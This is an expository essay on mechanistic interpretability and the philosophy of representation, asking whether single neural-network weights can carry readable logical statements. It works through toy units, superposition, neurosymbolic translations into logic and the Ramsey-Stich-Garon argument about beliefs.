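# Meaning in neural-network weights and the limits of human-readable concepts

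## What would it mean for a weight to carry a statement?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. A toy network may have a dozen weights, while the language models behind today's chatbots have many billions. Engineers can print out every weight and still not know why the program does what it does. The field that studies this problem is called interpretability, and its "mechanistic" branch does so by analysing the networks' internal parts.

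One claim is that every weight of a neural network can carry a logically meaningful statement, such as "penguins do not fly". A related claim is that people can read only some of these statements, because reading one means holding all its properties in mind at once, and people can hold only a few. A statement whose exceptions have their own exceptions is harder still, because the reader must remember each unfinished step while working through the next.

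How plausible the first claim is depends almost entirely on what "carry" means. Sorting that out takes a little machinery.

### One unit by hand

The basic element of a network is the unit, or neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

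Take a toy unit for telling whether an animal flies. It has two inputs, "is a bird" and "is a penguin", each either 1 or 0. The weight on "bird" is 1, the weight on "penguin" is −2, and the bias is −0.2.

- For a sparrow the sum is 1×1 + (−2)×0 − 0.2 = 0.8, and ReLU leaves it at 0.8.
- For a penguin it is 1×1 + (−2)×1 − 0.2 = −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0.
- For a trout it is −0.2, so again 0.

The values 0.8, 0 and 0 are the unit's activations on those three inputs. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed. A layer is a set of units that work in parallel, and the next layer takes their activations as input in a list of numbers called a vector.

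Training starts from arbitrary weights, measures the error on an example, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. If the penguin weight had started at 0, a penguin would produce 0.8 where the right answer is 0. The squared error would be 0.64, and it would grow at a rate of 1.6 as the penguin weight went up, so training would lower that weight. It would also lower the bird weight, since that input was on too, but training on the next sparrow would raise it again. Penguin examples would stop changing the weights once the penguin's sum reached zero. With the bird weight at 1, this is true for any penguin weight of −0.8 or lower. So if −2 carries the statement "penguins do not fly", −0.9 carries it just as well, and the exact number has no meaning of its own in this example.

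Modern language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn reads from that vector and adds to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, and the layers between them consist of ordinary units like the one above. A final matrix of weights turns the vector into a score for every token that might come next. A weight is still just a multiplier, but almost everything one part of the model passes to another has to go through the same rather narrow vector, which matters a lot for what a single weight can mean.

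### From numbers to statements

A statement is a claim that can be true or false. A concept sorts cases into those that fall under it and those that do not, and its properties are the attributes that define it, such as feathers and a beak for "bird". A unit that is active only on penguins stands for at most the concept "penguin", which is neither true nor false. A weight seems a better candidate for carrying a statement because it connects two units. If one unit stands for penguins and the other for flying, a strongly negative weight between them amounts to "penguins do not fly", but either of those assumptions can be wrong.

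In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) follow the philosopher David Chalmers in noting that researchers' talk of "features" blurs the difference between representing a thing or a property and representing a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They treat it as an open question how a network might build representations of facts out of representations of things and properties. They also rightly object that "feature" sometimes means a piece of the network and sometimes the thing in the world that the piece stands for, which philosophers call the vehicle and the content. From here on, "feature" means the vehicle, a pattern in the activations that is often a direction.

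In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) consider what gives a vehicle its content by looking at four things: whether an internal state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it comes in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. The group, drawn from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, declines to pick one definition and admits that its members might not agree on one.

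A signal can contain useful information in an unusable format. The signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, in the sense that a clever enough decoder could extract it, but a simple weighted sum could not. Information can also be useful and in a usable format, yet go unused. Neuroscientists credit one area of the monkey brain with representing motion partly because interfering with it changes the monkey's judgements about which way dots are moving. Correlation alone would not have shown that the monkey uses the information in that area. *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks* (2012) quantified part of this by counting only the information that internal states share with the environment beyond what the sensors already supply.

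If correlation were enough for representation, nothing could ever be misrepresented. Baker and colleagues use the example of people seeing faces in electrical outlets. If a patch of brain responds to faces and outlets alike, then by the correlation standard it correctly represents "face or outlet". Its response to an outlet counts as a mistake only if its job is to find other people. The possibility of error is crucial for statements, because a statement must be capable of being false.

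Their account is about internal states, which vary with the current input. A weight stays the same across inputs, so it cannot correlate with the current one. It depends on the training data. If the penguins in the training examples had flown, the penguin weight would have been different. So if a weight is about anything, it is about the training examples taken together, which suits a generalisation like "penguins do not fly" much better than a report like "there is a penguin here".

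In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from the activations in some layer, the information is present there. The layer may still play no part in refusing, because something earlier in the network could be causing both the activations and the refusals. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the model uses them, at least under the conditions of the test. Neither result justifies labeling them "the refusal mechanism", and Joshi and colleagues warn against projecting human concepts onto "alien" structure.

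A label can be correct for reasons unconnected with the weights. In a recent report, Takehi and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of a small game-playing network, and Astra named the game. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out a problem with such tests: 32×32 inputs and ten outputs already suggest that a network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, before anyone reads the weights.

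### Three readings of the first claim

On the weakest reading, the first claim is only that every weight has some true description of its role. This is trivially true. The penguin weight multiplies one number by −2 and adds the result to a sum, and one can write a true sentence like this for every weight in any network. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) makes the same point about whole networks, where a neuron-by-neuron description of how inputs become outputs is perfectly accurate. But that description is about as long as the network itself and of little use.

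On a stronger reading, each weight has a description that makes a claim about the world the network models, such as "penguins do not fly". For a language model the world is text, so a description might be "in words printed in capitals, E often follows IN". Such a description is a real statement because it can be false, but it could fill forty pages or use concepts that no one has ever needed.

In the strongest sense, a weight carries a statement only if it has a readable description that is about the world. A readable description is short, uses concepts people have, and is still correct on inputs that nobody consulted when writing it.

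Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, turn part of this into a test. They set one weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change. A second language model then writes a short rule describing those places. To check the rule, they switch the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies. A good rule restores most of the lost performance, and its negation restores very little. The rule must also apply to at most half of all positions (otherwise "always" would pass) and keep working on new text.

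Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe one weight, in a network trained on Python code, with the rule "the current token is *import* or *from*". Restoring the weight at those two words alone recovers 100% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers 0%. But the rule is only the "if" part of an if-then statement because, as they stress, it gives the inputs on which the weight matters and leaves out what the weight then does.

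A connection can have a true role without carrying a readable statement. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights that can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting the final "E" after "IN". But along the direct path from the current token to the output scores, the strongest connection from "IN" leads to "utions". It is true that this connection raises the score of "utions" when the current token is "IN". But the connection fails as a claim about text, because "utions" never follows "IN" in the training set.

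The connection exists because the model represents 4,096 tokens in a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. A connection from one token to another is a "virtual weight", which is computed rather than stored, by multiplying stored weights and summing over those 256 dimensions. Each stored weight on the "IN" side enters the sums for all 4,096 possible outputs, so training cannot set one connection without disturbing others. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the unwanted results interference weights, which are real connections but also "essentially noise".

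Reading the connection as a false belief about English spelling overinterprets it. A false statement such as "all birds fly" is still a statement, but something is a mistake only if it fails at a function it has, and it is hard to say what function this connection has. It was not needed for any training example, it affects the output about a thousandth as much as the most effective connections from the same token, and the model does slightly better without it.

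### Three features in two dimensions

A network would be easiest to read if it had one unit per concept. Some networks come close in places. For example, researchers have found units in image classifiers that respond to curves and little else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that such units seem to be rare in large language models.

The older alternative is a distributed representation, in which many units represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. For example, two units can represent "penguin" as the pattern (0.7, 0.7) and "violin" as (0.7, −0.7). A later layer can tell the patterns apart perfectly because they are at right angles, but neither unit represents penguins or violins by itself.

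Superposition goes further and stores more features than there are dimensions, so that right angles run out. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a network that squeezes a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then tries to recover the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. With three equally common and equally important features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Call the features penguin, violin and Tuesday. The weights are then

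$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

with one column for each feature. Feed in "penguin" alone, and $h$ is (1, 0). Multiplying by $W^\top$ gives 1 for penguin and −0.5 for each of the others. The two −0.5s are interference, and ReLU (with the bias at zero) wipes them out, so the network returns exactly what went in. Feed in penguin and violin together, and each comes back at half strength. With all three at once, the arrows cancel and nothing comes back at all.

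So the trick works only if features are sparse, meaning that they are seldom present together. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the trained network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition for this toy model, which is that the represented features can avoid overlapping only if they don't outnumber the dimensions.

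Now try to read one weight. The violin column puts −0.5 on the first hidden unit. But that unit goes up for penguins and down for violins and Tuesdays, which is no concept anyone has. Worse, turn the whole triangle by 30 degrees:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.87 & -0.87 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The angles between the arrows are unchanged, so the network gives exactly the same output on every input. But all six weights have changed, and the one from Tuesday to the first unit has gone from −0.5 to 0. If that weight carried a statement before, the network evidently works the same without the statement there. The rotation leaves the outputs unchanged because the two hidden units apply no function of their own. With a ReLU on each unit, the rotation would change the outputs. The ReLUs could also encourage features to line up with units, though Elhage and colleagues found that they often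 do not.

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "very unclear" how far a toy model like this generalises. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still presents its diagram of when superposition occurs as a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer of every model. The stray connection to "utions" is better evidence because it comes from a transformer trained on real text, though a very small one.

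### What there is to read

The triangle contains each kind of object that researchers try to read. A weight is one of the six numbers, a unit is a row of $W$, and a direction is one of the three arrows. In this example, each arrow stands for a concept.

The newest candidate is the parameter component, a pattern of weights as large as the network itself. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for components that add up to the network's actual weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input and each as simple as possible. On each input, the needed components must also suffice when any combination of the others is removed. In the triangle, as *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) explains, each component is one column of $W$ with zeros everywhere else. The violin component is the pair (−0.5, 0.87). When only a violin is present,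 one can delete the other two columns without changing the output. Unlike the six separate numbers, the component is still recognisable as the violin component after the rotation. It carries only the statement that a violin in the input gives a violin in the output, because all this network does is copy.

In a real network nobody knows the columns in advance, so an optimisation procedure has to find them. Bushnaq and colleagues have done this for a language model with 67 million weights. They describe components that meet their conditions as strong candidates for the network's true mechanisms, but add in a footnote that this assumes such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. They think the best one may depend on the goal, such as controlling the network's outputs or understanding how it generalises.

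## Can a network be written so that every weight is a logical statement?

Yes, if someone decides what the units stand for before choosing the weights. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, point out, the paper usually credited with founding the study of artificial neural networks treated them as a kind of logic. In that paper, published in 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as units that either fire or stay silent. In the form textbooks use today, such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. With true written as 1 and false as 0, the basic operations of logic need these settings:

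| Operation | Weights | Threshold | The unit outputs 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 and 1 | 2 | both inputs are 1 |
| A OR B | 1 and 1 | 1 | at least one input is 1 |
| NOT A | −1 | 0 | the input is 0 |

McCulloch and Pitts handled "not" a little differently, by letting a single active inhibitory input stop a unit from firing whatever its other inputs are. Units that compute "and", "or" and "not" can be connected to build a network for any formula made of these operations.

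The AND unit and the OR unit have the same weights and differ only in the threshold. So a weight of 1 from A doesn't show whether A is required or is enough on its own, because the unit's logical formula depends on all its weights and its threshold together.

### From rules to weights

Knowledge-based networks apply the same idea to sets of if-then rules. In KBANN, a system from 1994, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik turned rules into the starting weights of a network, so that training could begin from what people already knew. For example, a threshold unit can represent the rule "an animal flies if it is a bird and not a penguin" with a weight of 1 from "bird", −1 from "penguin" and a threshold of 1. To add the rule "an animal flies if it is a bat", a network can use one unit for each rule and feed both into an OR unit.

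Even in a network built this way, weights and rules need not match one to one. d'Avila Garcez and Odense work through a small network for the fact A and the rules "C if A" and "C if B". Units A and B both feed a hidden unit, which feeds C. A's bias keeps it on and B's bias keeps it off. If only A is on at the start, the hidden unit turns on at the first update and C at the second. Nothing changes after that, so C stays on, as the rules imply. But "C if A" takes two weights, and the weight from the hidden unit to C is used for both rules.

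The rules are also guaranteed to be present only before training. d'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that they may disappear as the network learns from data. Training may preserve the rules that are relevant and useful, but no theorem ensures this.

Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program in a language called RASP into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Program steps that collect information from other positions in the text become attention layers, and steps that work on one position at a time become layers of ordinary units. Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. Because the compiler determines what each part does, researchers can test an interpretability tool by running it on the compiled weights and comparing its output with the program.

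### From weights to statements

In KBANN and Tracr, people supply the meaning and derive the weights from it. Nobody chooses the weights of a trained network, but *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2020) gives a way to turn each of its connections into a statement.

The statements are defaults, which are generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "typical birds fly". In symbols, this is T(Bird) ⊑ Fly, where T(Bird) is the set of typical birds and ⊑ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. Each default also has a number attached, which is positive if the default is plausible and negative if it is implausible.

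The translation itself is short. Give every unit $k$ a concept name $C_k$, including the hidden units. Then, for every connection into unit $k$ from a unit $j$, with weight $w_{kj}$, write down the default

$$\mathbf{T}(C_k) \sqsubseteq C_j \quad \text{with weight } w_{kj}.$$

The result is a list with one default per weight. A bias counts as the weight on an extra input that is always 1, so its default is effectively "typical penguins are things", which is true of anything.

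A connection from $j$ to $k$ represents a default about typical members of $C_k$, so the default runs in the opposite direction to the signal. The default "typical penguins fly", with a negative number, therefore belongs to a connection from a Flies unit into a Penguin unit. The toy unit for flying instead had a connection from "penguin" into flying with a weight of −2, which represents "typical fliers are penguins", at −2. These are different statements because a true default can become false when reversed, as when "typical canaries fly" becomes "typical fliers are canaries".

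To say what makes a default true, Giordano and Theseider Dupré use the network's own activations. They take a finite set of inputs, for example all the animals in the training data. An input $x$ falls under the concept $C_k$ to a degree between 0 and 1, and that degree, $C_k(x)$, is simply the activation of unit $k$ on $x$. Each input also gets a score for each concept:

$$W_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, C_j(x)$$

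The higher the score, the more typical $x$ is of $C_k$. (An input that falls under $C_k$ to degree 0 gets a score of minus infinity.)

Their Proposition 1 is that these activations always form a "coherent" model of the list of defaults. A model is coherent if, of any two inputs, the one with the higher score for $C_k$ also falls under $C_k$ to the higher degree. This holds because the unit computes the score $W_k(x)$ as its sum, then applies its activation function to that sum to get the degree $C_k(x)$. If the function is strictly increasing, it keeps the inputs in the same order.

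The result therefore requires every unit's activation function to be strictly increasing, with values above 0 and no higher than 1. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, an S-shaped function common in older networks, satisfies this, but ReLU does not because it is flat below 0 and has no upper limit. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also give a weaker version for functions with flat stretches, such as a ReLU capped at 1. In this version, a higher degree still implies a higher score, but not the other way round.

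### A worked example

Suppose a unit called Penguin has three inputs, Bird with a weight of +2, Flies with −3 and Swims with +1. Its defaults are

- T(Penguin) ⊑ Bird, +2
- T(Penguin) ⊑ Flies, −3
- T(Penguin) ⊑ Swims, +1

and, with a sigmoid and no bias, five inputs come out as follows.

| Input | Bird | Flies | Swims | Score | Degree of Penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
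| trout | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| duck | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| sparrow | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.27 |

The two rankings agree, as Proposition 1 guarantees. The flightless bird that swims ranks first, and the flying bird that doesn't swim ranks last, below the brick. Adding a bias would change the degrees but not the order.

If the penguin is taken off the list, the most typical Penguin left is the trout, so "typical penguins are birds" is false in this model. Yet the weight on Bird is still +2, and Proposition 1 still holds. A weighted default only contributes to a score, and coherence does not require the sentence attached to it to be true. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also note that in the simpler version of their semantics, where an input either falls under a concept or does not, a model need not satisfy all the defaults. The +2 guarantees that being a bird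 raises an input's Penguin score by 2, but whether typical penguins are birds also depends on the other weights and on which inputs one considers.

The published examples look more natural because people wrote the numbers by hand. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back* (Giordano, 2021) gives penguins the defaults Bird at +100, Fly at −70 and Black at +50. *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2022) uses these defaults to compare two animals. Reddy is a red bird that flies, so he scores 100 − 70 = 30 as a penguin. Opus doesn't fly, and is a bird and black to degree 0.8 each, so he scores 80 + 40 = 120. Reddy scores higher as a bird, with 120 to Opus's 100, because flying counts towards being a bird.

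If we next rename Bird "unit 17", the first default becomes T(Penguin) ⊑ Unit17, with weight +2. It is still well formed, the numbers in the table don't change, and the proof of Proposition 1 still holds because it never uses the names. But someone reading the default no longer learns anything about penguins.

*From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) assigns a concept to each hidden unit in a trained network, but this only gives the unit a name. Giordano and Theseider Dupré concede that the meaning of hidden units is "usually unknown". To illustrate a statement about hidden units, they use a well-known early network that Geoffrey Hinton trained on family relationships, where researchers did know what some units stood for. One can ask of that network whether an old person's husband is normally old as well.

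Unit 17 has a definition, which is that an input falls under it to the degree that the unit is active. But under this definition, the default is a statement about the network, and it is as trivially true as "this weight multiplies a number by 2".

### Formulas without hidden names

There is an obvious way to get rid of the name "unit 17", which is to spell it out in terms of the units that feed it, and to spell those out in turn, until only the network's inputs are left. Zhang and Bölcskei (2024), in *Extracting Formulae in Many-Valued Logic from Deep Neural Networks*, do this for ReLU networks. They use Łukasiewicz logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its basic operations are

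$$\neg x = 1 - x, \qquad x \oplus y = \min(1,\, x+y), \qquad x \odot y = \max(0,\, x+y-1).$$

When every value is 0 or 1, these operations are ordinary NOT, OR and AND. For values in between, they are sums with a floor of 0 or a ceiling of 1, which ReLU units can compute. An older theorem by Robert McNaughton shows that the functions such formulas can express are continuous and consist of finitely many linear pieces with whole-number coefficients. ReLU networks with whole-number weights compute functions of the same sort. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that every such network with inputs and output between 0 and 1 has a formula that gives the same value on every input, and that every formula has a matching network.

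Their procedure first replaces each ReLU with one or more units that also have a ceiling at 1. This is possible because the inputs are bounded, and so are the sums inside the network. Then it translates the units one by one. In one of their examples the unit computes $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - 1$, with a floor at 0 and a ceiling at 1. Call the inputs Bird, Flies and Swims, and the formula is

$$\text{Bird} \odot (\text{Swims} \odot \neg\,\text{Flies}),$$

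or "a bird that swims and does not fly". Finally, the procedure substitutes the formulas of earlier units into those of later ones, and the hidden names disappear.

Trained networks rarely have whole-number weights, so Zhang and Bölcskei extend the method to a logic that can also multiply a truth value by a real number between 0 and 1. The toy unit for flying, with weights of 1 on "bird" and −2 on "penguin" and a bias of −0.2, then becomes

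$$\text{Bird} \odot \neg(\text{Penguin} \oplus \text{Penguin} \oplus 0.2).$$

This has the same value as the unit's output on every input. The weight of −2 is represented by the word "Penguin" written twice inside a negation, which is only part of a statement about animals. No complete statement corresponds to the weight alone.

*Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* (2026) *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas*

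 characterises neural networks with two other extensions of the same logic. d'Avila Garcez and Odense list comparable results for further kinds of network, including one that matches transformers with a version of first-order logic. They caution that a proof that a match exists does not necessarily tell anyone how to translate a given network.

Removing the hidden names makes the formula longer. To translate a unit, Zhang and Bölcskei lower the weight of one input by 1, which leaves two smaller units to translate, so each step can double the formula. If the absolute values of a unit's weights add up to $m$, its formula can mention inputs up to $2^m - 1$ times. For the Penguin unit, with its sigmoid replaced by a floor and ceiling, $m$ is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6 and the limit is 63. When every input is yes or no, the formula simplifies to "does not fly, and is a bird or swims", which again counts the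 trout as a penguin.

Substituting formulas into one another multiplies their lengths. Zhang and Bölcskei demonstrate this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its formula is $(x \oplus x) \odot \neg(x \odot x)$, in which $x$ appears four times. Feeding the function into itself $s$ times over gives a sawtooth. A deep network that computes the sawtooth by repeating the same layers has a formula of length $4^s$, which is 1,024 at $s = 5$. A network with a single hidden layer can compute the same sawtooth, but the length of its formula grows like $2^{2^{s+1}}$, which is about 18 quintillion at $s = 5$. The length of the formula therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes.

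They also generated random formulas containing 4 to 14 mentions of their inputs, built deep networks from them, and ran the procedure on those networks. The extracted formulas were almost as short as the originals. This is encouraging because it shows that the procedure can recover a short formula built into a network. But these networks were never trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether training ever produces such a formula.

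### Is the translation trivial?

One can read any statement into any network if one is free to choose what the network's states mean. d'Avila Garcez and Odense raise this problem against their own field. To say that a network encodes some body of knowledge, one needs a map from its states to their meanings. If any map is allowed, even a network that always settles into the same state can be said to encode anything, because that state can be assigned any meaning. The philosopher John Searle made a similar argument about minds and computers when he claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, under a suitable description of its molecules. Similarly, the threshold unit for AND computes OR if 0 is read as true and 1 as false.

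d'Avila Garcez and Odense reply that only some maps should count. The usual one for simple logic assigns one statement to each unit, true when the unit is on and false when it is off. They also want the encoded knowledge to fit the concepts in the data and to be of some use to the network in learning. But they admit that the field has no general conditions that ensure this.

The translation into defaults doesn't have Searle's problem, since the weights determine the numbers and the activations determine the degrees. But it may be only a change of notation. In their first paper, Giordano and Theseider Dupré noted that the defaults don't determine the activation function, so the same list describes every network that has the same weights and an activation function that meets the condition. Their later work closes this gap by requiring that $C_k(x) = \varphi(W_k(x))$, where $\varphi$ is the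 activation function. But this is the unit's equation with concept names in place of unit numbers.

The best defense of the new notation is that a computer can use it to prove things about the network. Giordano and Theseider Dupré tried this on a network with three hidden units that had learned to classify robots from 17 yes-or-no inputs. The correct rule was "the jacket is red, or the head and body have the same shape". They turned the weights into defaults, rounded the activations to a few levels, and used a logic solver to check whether typical members of the output class satisfy the rule. The solver confirmed this in under ten seconds. The rule describes robots in terms anyone can understand, even though the hidden units never got meaningful names. However, the result applies to the network as a whole, and only to the inputs with the highest output. There are also only 432 possible robot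 descriptions, so they could have run the network on all of them.

Larger lists of weighted defaults are harder to reason about. *Complexity and scalability of defeasible reasoning in many-valued weighted knowledge bases* (Alviano, Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) proves that deciding whether a default follows from such a list is NP-hard, even when the list contains only weighted defaults. This means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. Someone who understood each default could still be unable to work out what they imply together.

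*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) gives a stronger reason to translate networks into logic. Many different ReLU networks compute the same function, and the translation helps to determine which sets of weights are equivalent. The paper translates each network with whole-number weights into a formula, then uses the axioms of Łukasiewicz logic to rewrite one formula into another. A completeness theorem guarantees that such rewriting can connect any two formulas with the same truth values.

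None of these uses requires hidden units to have a meaning. In their framework, d'Avila Garcez and Odense leave hidden units out of the map from states to meanings, on the grounds that designers add them for computing power and don't intend them to have an interpretation. Giordano and her colleagues assign a concept to every hidden unit, which makes every weight a statement, but they have only a name for most of those concepts.

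## Is what a trained network knows divided among its weights?

Training adjusts all the weights of a network together, and nothing in the procedure makes one weight responsible for one piece of what the network learns. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that what many networks learn has no separate pieces. They claimed that if human memory works like such a network, people do not have beliefs, just as burning things turned out not to contain phlogiston.

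### Beliefs one at a time

The argument starts from assumptions people make when they explain each other's behaviour, which Ramsey and colleagues call propositional modularity. On this view a belief has a meaning, causes other beliefs and actions, and is "functionally discrete", so a person can gain or lose it while the rest stay the same. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. A belief can also play no part in a conclusion it could have led to. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train isn't running. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one did.

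Ramsey and colleagues then trained a small network, Network A, to judge whether sentences about animals were true. It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. Half of the inputs encoded the animal and half encoded what it has, so "dogs have fur" was entered as 11000011 00001111. They trained it on ten true sentences and six false ones, such as "fish have fleas", until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted a new sentence, "cats have legs", and rejected another, "cats have scales". Network B had the same design and was trained on the same sentences plus one more, "fish have eggs".

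The argument goes like this:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as discrete states, each of which may or may not play a part in a given piece of thinking.
2. In Network A every answer depends on many weights, every weight helps with many sentences, and no hidden unit stands for anything in particular.
3. So no part of the network is the belief that dogs have fur, and it makes no sense to ask whether that belief contributed to an answer about cats.
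4. If human memory is like this, and the network describes thinking itself and not merely the wiring underneath, then nothing in people matches what common sense calls a belief.

They add that Networks A and B differ in many weights, and that no one of these weights is the belief that fish have eggs. Both networks store "dogs have fur", but a description of their weights would reveal nothing they have in common.

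The argument applies only to networks whose hidden units have no clear meaning. When units do stand for features, Ramsey and colleagues accept that a strongly positive connection might represent "if the first feature is present, so is the second". They therefore accept the first claim for networks with meaningful units but deny it for most trained networks.

The comparison between A and B is the weakest part of the argument. Two training runs that start from different arbitrary weights usually end with different weights even on identical sentences, so a difference between two networks need not show where the extra sentence is stored. The philosopher Andy Clark and others looked for what the networks have in common in their activations instead, since networks with different weights can still group their inputs in the same way. Ramsey and colleagues had an answer to the simplest version of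 this idea, which treats a belief as a pattern of activations. "Dogs have fur" produces the activations 21, 75, 73 and 12 in Network A's hidden units only while the sentence is at the input, but people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. One could say that the lasting belief is the network's disposition to produce those activations. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so nobody could say that one of them was having an effect and another was not.

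Ramsey and colleagues relied on Paul Smolensky's account of these networks, which compared them to quantum mechanics and older theories of the mind to classical mechanics. This comparison leaves room for beliefs as a good approximation, because few people think quantum mechanics showed that the objects of classical physics don't exist. Ramsey and colleagues saw that this was a difficulty for their argument and preferred to compare beliefs to caloric, the fluid that heat was once thought to be.

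Their most important concession was that a hidden code in networks would seriously undermine their argument. A computer, for example, may scatter the parts of a sentence all over its memory and still be able to delete that sentence alone. But they wrote that it was up to critics to show that networks were likely to have a code of this kind.

At least in a simple case, such a code is easy to build. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, treat a fact as a pair of vectors, a key for the thing in question and a value for the answer. The simplest memory multiplies each value by its key and adds up the results. Give a sparrow the key (0.6, 0.8) and a penguin the key (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles, and let "flies" be (1, 1) and "swims" be (1, −1). The weights are then

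$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $W$ by the sparrow's key gives (1, 1), and multiplying it by the penguin's key gives (1, −1), as it should. All four weights mix a share of one fact with a share of the other. Yet subtracting the first product deletes the sparrow fact and leaves the answer about penguins exactly as it was. And when the question is about the sparrow, the penguin's part of the sum contributes exactly zero, because the keys are at right angles. So the penguin fact is idle while all the weights that store it are in use, which is what Ramsey and colleagues thought made no sense. (Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel made a reply of this general kind in 1994, with a network of their own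 as the counterexample.)

Keys that outnumber the dimensions have to overlap, as features in superposition do, so Garcia and colleagues divide each answer into a signal from the right fact and cross-talk from all the others. There is also more than one way to split the matrix. Storing its two columns as the values for the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the same $W$. The split into a sparrow fact and a penguin fact is natural only because the memory is used to answer questions about sparrows and penguins.

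Garcia and colleagues prove that an ordinary layer of units can be rewritten exactly as a similar sum over stored examples. But the theorem uses whatever outputs the layer produces, so almost any sufficiently long and varied list of inputs would work just as well. Like the translations into logic, it provides a form in which facts could be separate, but it doesn't identify the facts the network learned in training.

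In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) revives the project that Ramsey and colleagues thought hopeless. He wants to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions, such as believing something, aiming at it or giving it a probability. He argues that a list of active concepts is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". His long-term goal is "thought logging", in which a program would use a network's internal state to record the network's goals and judgements as they change. For a chess program, an entry might record that it aims to win, or that it gives a probability of 0.8 to a certain queen move winning.

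Chalmers places lasting beliefs in the weights and momentary judgements in the activations, which is close to the position that Ramsey and colleagues rejected. But he doesn't need a separate part for each belief, since he thinks a system can have beliefs without being built out of them. He also points out that there may be infinitely many lasting beliefs, because a system that believes $p$ arguably also believes "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. A finite network could not give each of those its own weight.

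### Bits per weight

Another approach is to count the bits a network has learned. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, so a fact with 300 equally likely values contains $\log_2 300$, or about 8.2 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented millions of people, gave them random attributes, such as one of 300 universities, and trained language models on their biographies. Before training, a model can do no better than give the right university a probability of 1 in 300. If training raises this to 1 in 2, one bit of uncertainty remains, so the model has learned about 7.2 bits.

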